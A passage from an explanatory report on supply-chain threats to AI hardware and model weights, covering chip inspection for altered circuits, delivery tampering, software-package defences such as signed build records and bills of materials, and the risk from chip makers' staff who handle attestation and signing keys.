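Inspectors can look for altered circuits by removing a chip's layers, photographing them with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four chips with 40 deliberate differences between the design files and the silicon. They found 37 and missed three, all in the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. They also had about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit elements, few enough to check by hand.

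This is encouraging for older chips, but current AI chips have much smaller features and tens of billions of transistors. The comparison also needs the complete design, which customers rarely have. Wheeler noted that contracts can prevent even a chip's own designers from seeing parts bought from other companies or changes the factory makes to the layout.

Inspection of this kind destroys the chip, so a buyer can test only a sample. If an attacker had altered 1% of the chips in a delivery of 10,000, a buyer who tested 100 chips at random would have about a 63% chance of including an altered one. If the attacker had altered only the one chip that would go into a particular server, the chance would be 1%. Inspection therefore works better against a factory that alters its chips in bulk than against someone who targets a single customer.

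There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious circuit in an AI chip. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro server motherboards used by large American companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

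Tampering during delivery is better documented. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, published in 2014, showed NSA staff intercepting network equipment and adding surveillance devices before it reached the customer. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch illegal exports to China. A tracker cannot read model weights, but someone who has time to hide one inside a server might also have time to install an interposer.

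The lack of confirmed chip backdoors is weak evidence that there are none, since few customers could find one. Still, altering a chip is slow and expensive, and the attacker has to plan it long before the chip is in use. Someone with the resources to do it could probably recruit an administrator or steal a publishing token for less.

### What the defences can stop

Schneier on Security calls the standard defences for software packages "really boring" but necessary. The table compares them with defences for firmware and hardware.

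| Defence | Insider it can stop | Who could still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Signed build records | Someone with a stolen publishing token who uploads a file built elsewhere | The project's maintainers and whoever runs the build system |
| Component lists | None directly; they shorten the time a known bad package stays in use | Anyone whose harmful code has not yet been discovered |
| Open designs for hardware roots of trust | A designer who hides a backdoor in the published part of the chip | The factory, and staff who install the keys |
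| Independent firmware review | A supplier's programmer who adds harmful code | The reviewers, and whoever builds the final file |
| Approval from two suppliers | Staff at either supplier acting alone | People at both who work together, and any supplier the two share |

A signed build record identifies the source code a package came from and the system that built it. SLSA is a set of standards for such records, and Sigstore provides tools for signing them. The malicious Lightning releases came from a machine other than the project's build system, so a company that required a valid record from that system would have rejected them. In the SolarWinds attack disclosed in 2020, however, malicious software on the build machine itself replaced a source file during compilation, so a record signed by that machine would still have been valid.

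XZ Utils is a harder case. A rule that releases must come directly from the public repository would have exposed the extra file that activated the backdoor. But Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have put that file in the repository, hoping nobody would read it.

A software bill of materials lists every package and version in a product. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with these lists could have searched them for the two bad versions and replaced the exposed credentials the same day. Companies can also wait a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes. That delay would have avoided the malicious Lightning packages, but not the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

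A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip that checks the first firmware to run and holds the device's identity. Most designs are secret, but two have been published: OpenTitan, a project supported by Google, and Caliptra, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Outside specialists can look for mistakes or backdoors in them. As with published source code, though, the buyer still has to trust that the product matches what was published, which here means trusting the factory. The rest of the processor may also remain secret.

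One of the larger gaps in attestation is that it checks firmware only against the supplier's own fingerprints. Independent firmware review would address this. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a programme in which approved security companies examine a supplier's firmware and publish the fingerprint of the version they reviewed. A customer can compare that fingerprint with the one in the attestation report. A reviewer might also have noticed AMI's login flaw. But each review covers only one version, and suppliers may release an urgent update before anyone has examined it.

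Buying from several suppliers can make theft easier or harder, depending on how the developer uses them. Suppose two suppliers each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised. If the developer puts a full copy of the weights on each supplier's servers, a thief needs only one of them, and the risk rises to about 2%. The risk falls to 0.01% if independent hardware from both suppliers must approve before the key to the weights is released, because the thief then needs both. Apple follows the second approach for its most sensitive components, requiring evidence from two vendors.

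Two suppliers may be less independent than they look. Servers from competing brands can have the same AMI firmware, and competing chip designers often use the same factory. Buying from two suppliers still keeps some of the developer's services running if one has to withdraw its products.

### The chip maker's own staff

These measures do little about employees at a chip maker who handle its keys. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates for Nvidia's GPUs, which runs from the company's root certificate to the key that signs attestation reports. An employee who misused the key that certifies new devices could create an identity for a GPU that does not exist. One who copied a private key in the factory could impersonate a real GPU. Customers cannot check Nvidia's claim that it destroys all other copies.

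Employees who can sign firmware could do still more damage. If they could also add a malicious version's fingerprint to Nvidia's list of correct measurements, that version would pass attestation on any GPU that loaded it.

Chip makers can keep signing keys in tamper-resistant devices and require several people to approve each use. They can also design each chip to generate its own private key, so factory staff never handle the key. The staff who certify the matching public key would still need supervision, because they could certify a false one.

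A developer's own list of approved GPUs would exclude made-up devices, but it would not stop a thief who had copied the key of a GPU on the list. Nvidia would not revoke that GPU's certificate unless somebody noticed that the GPU seemed to be in two places.
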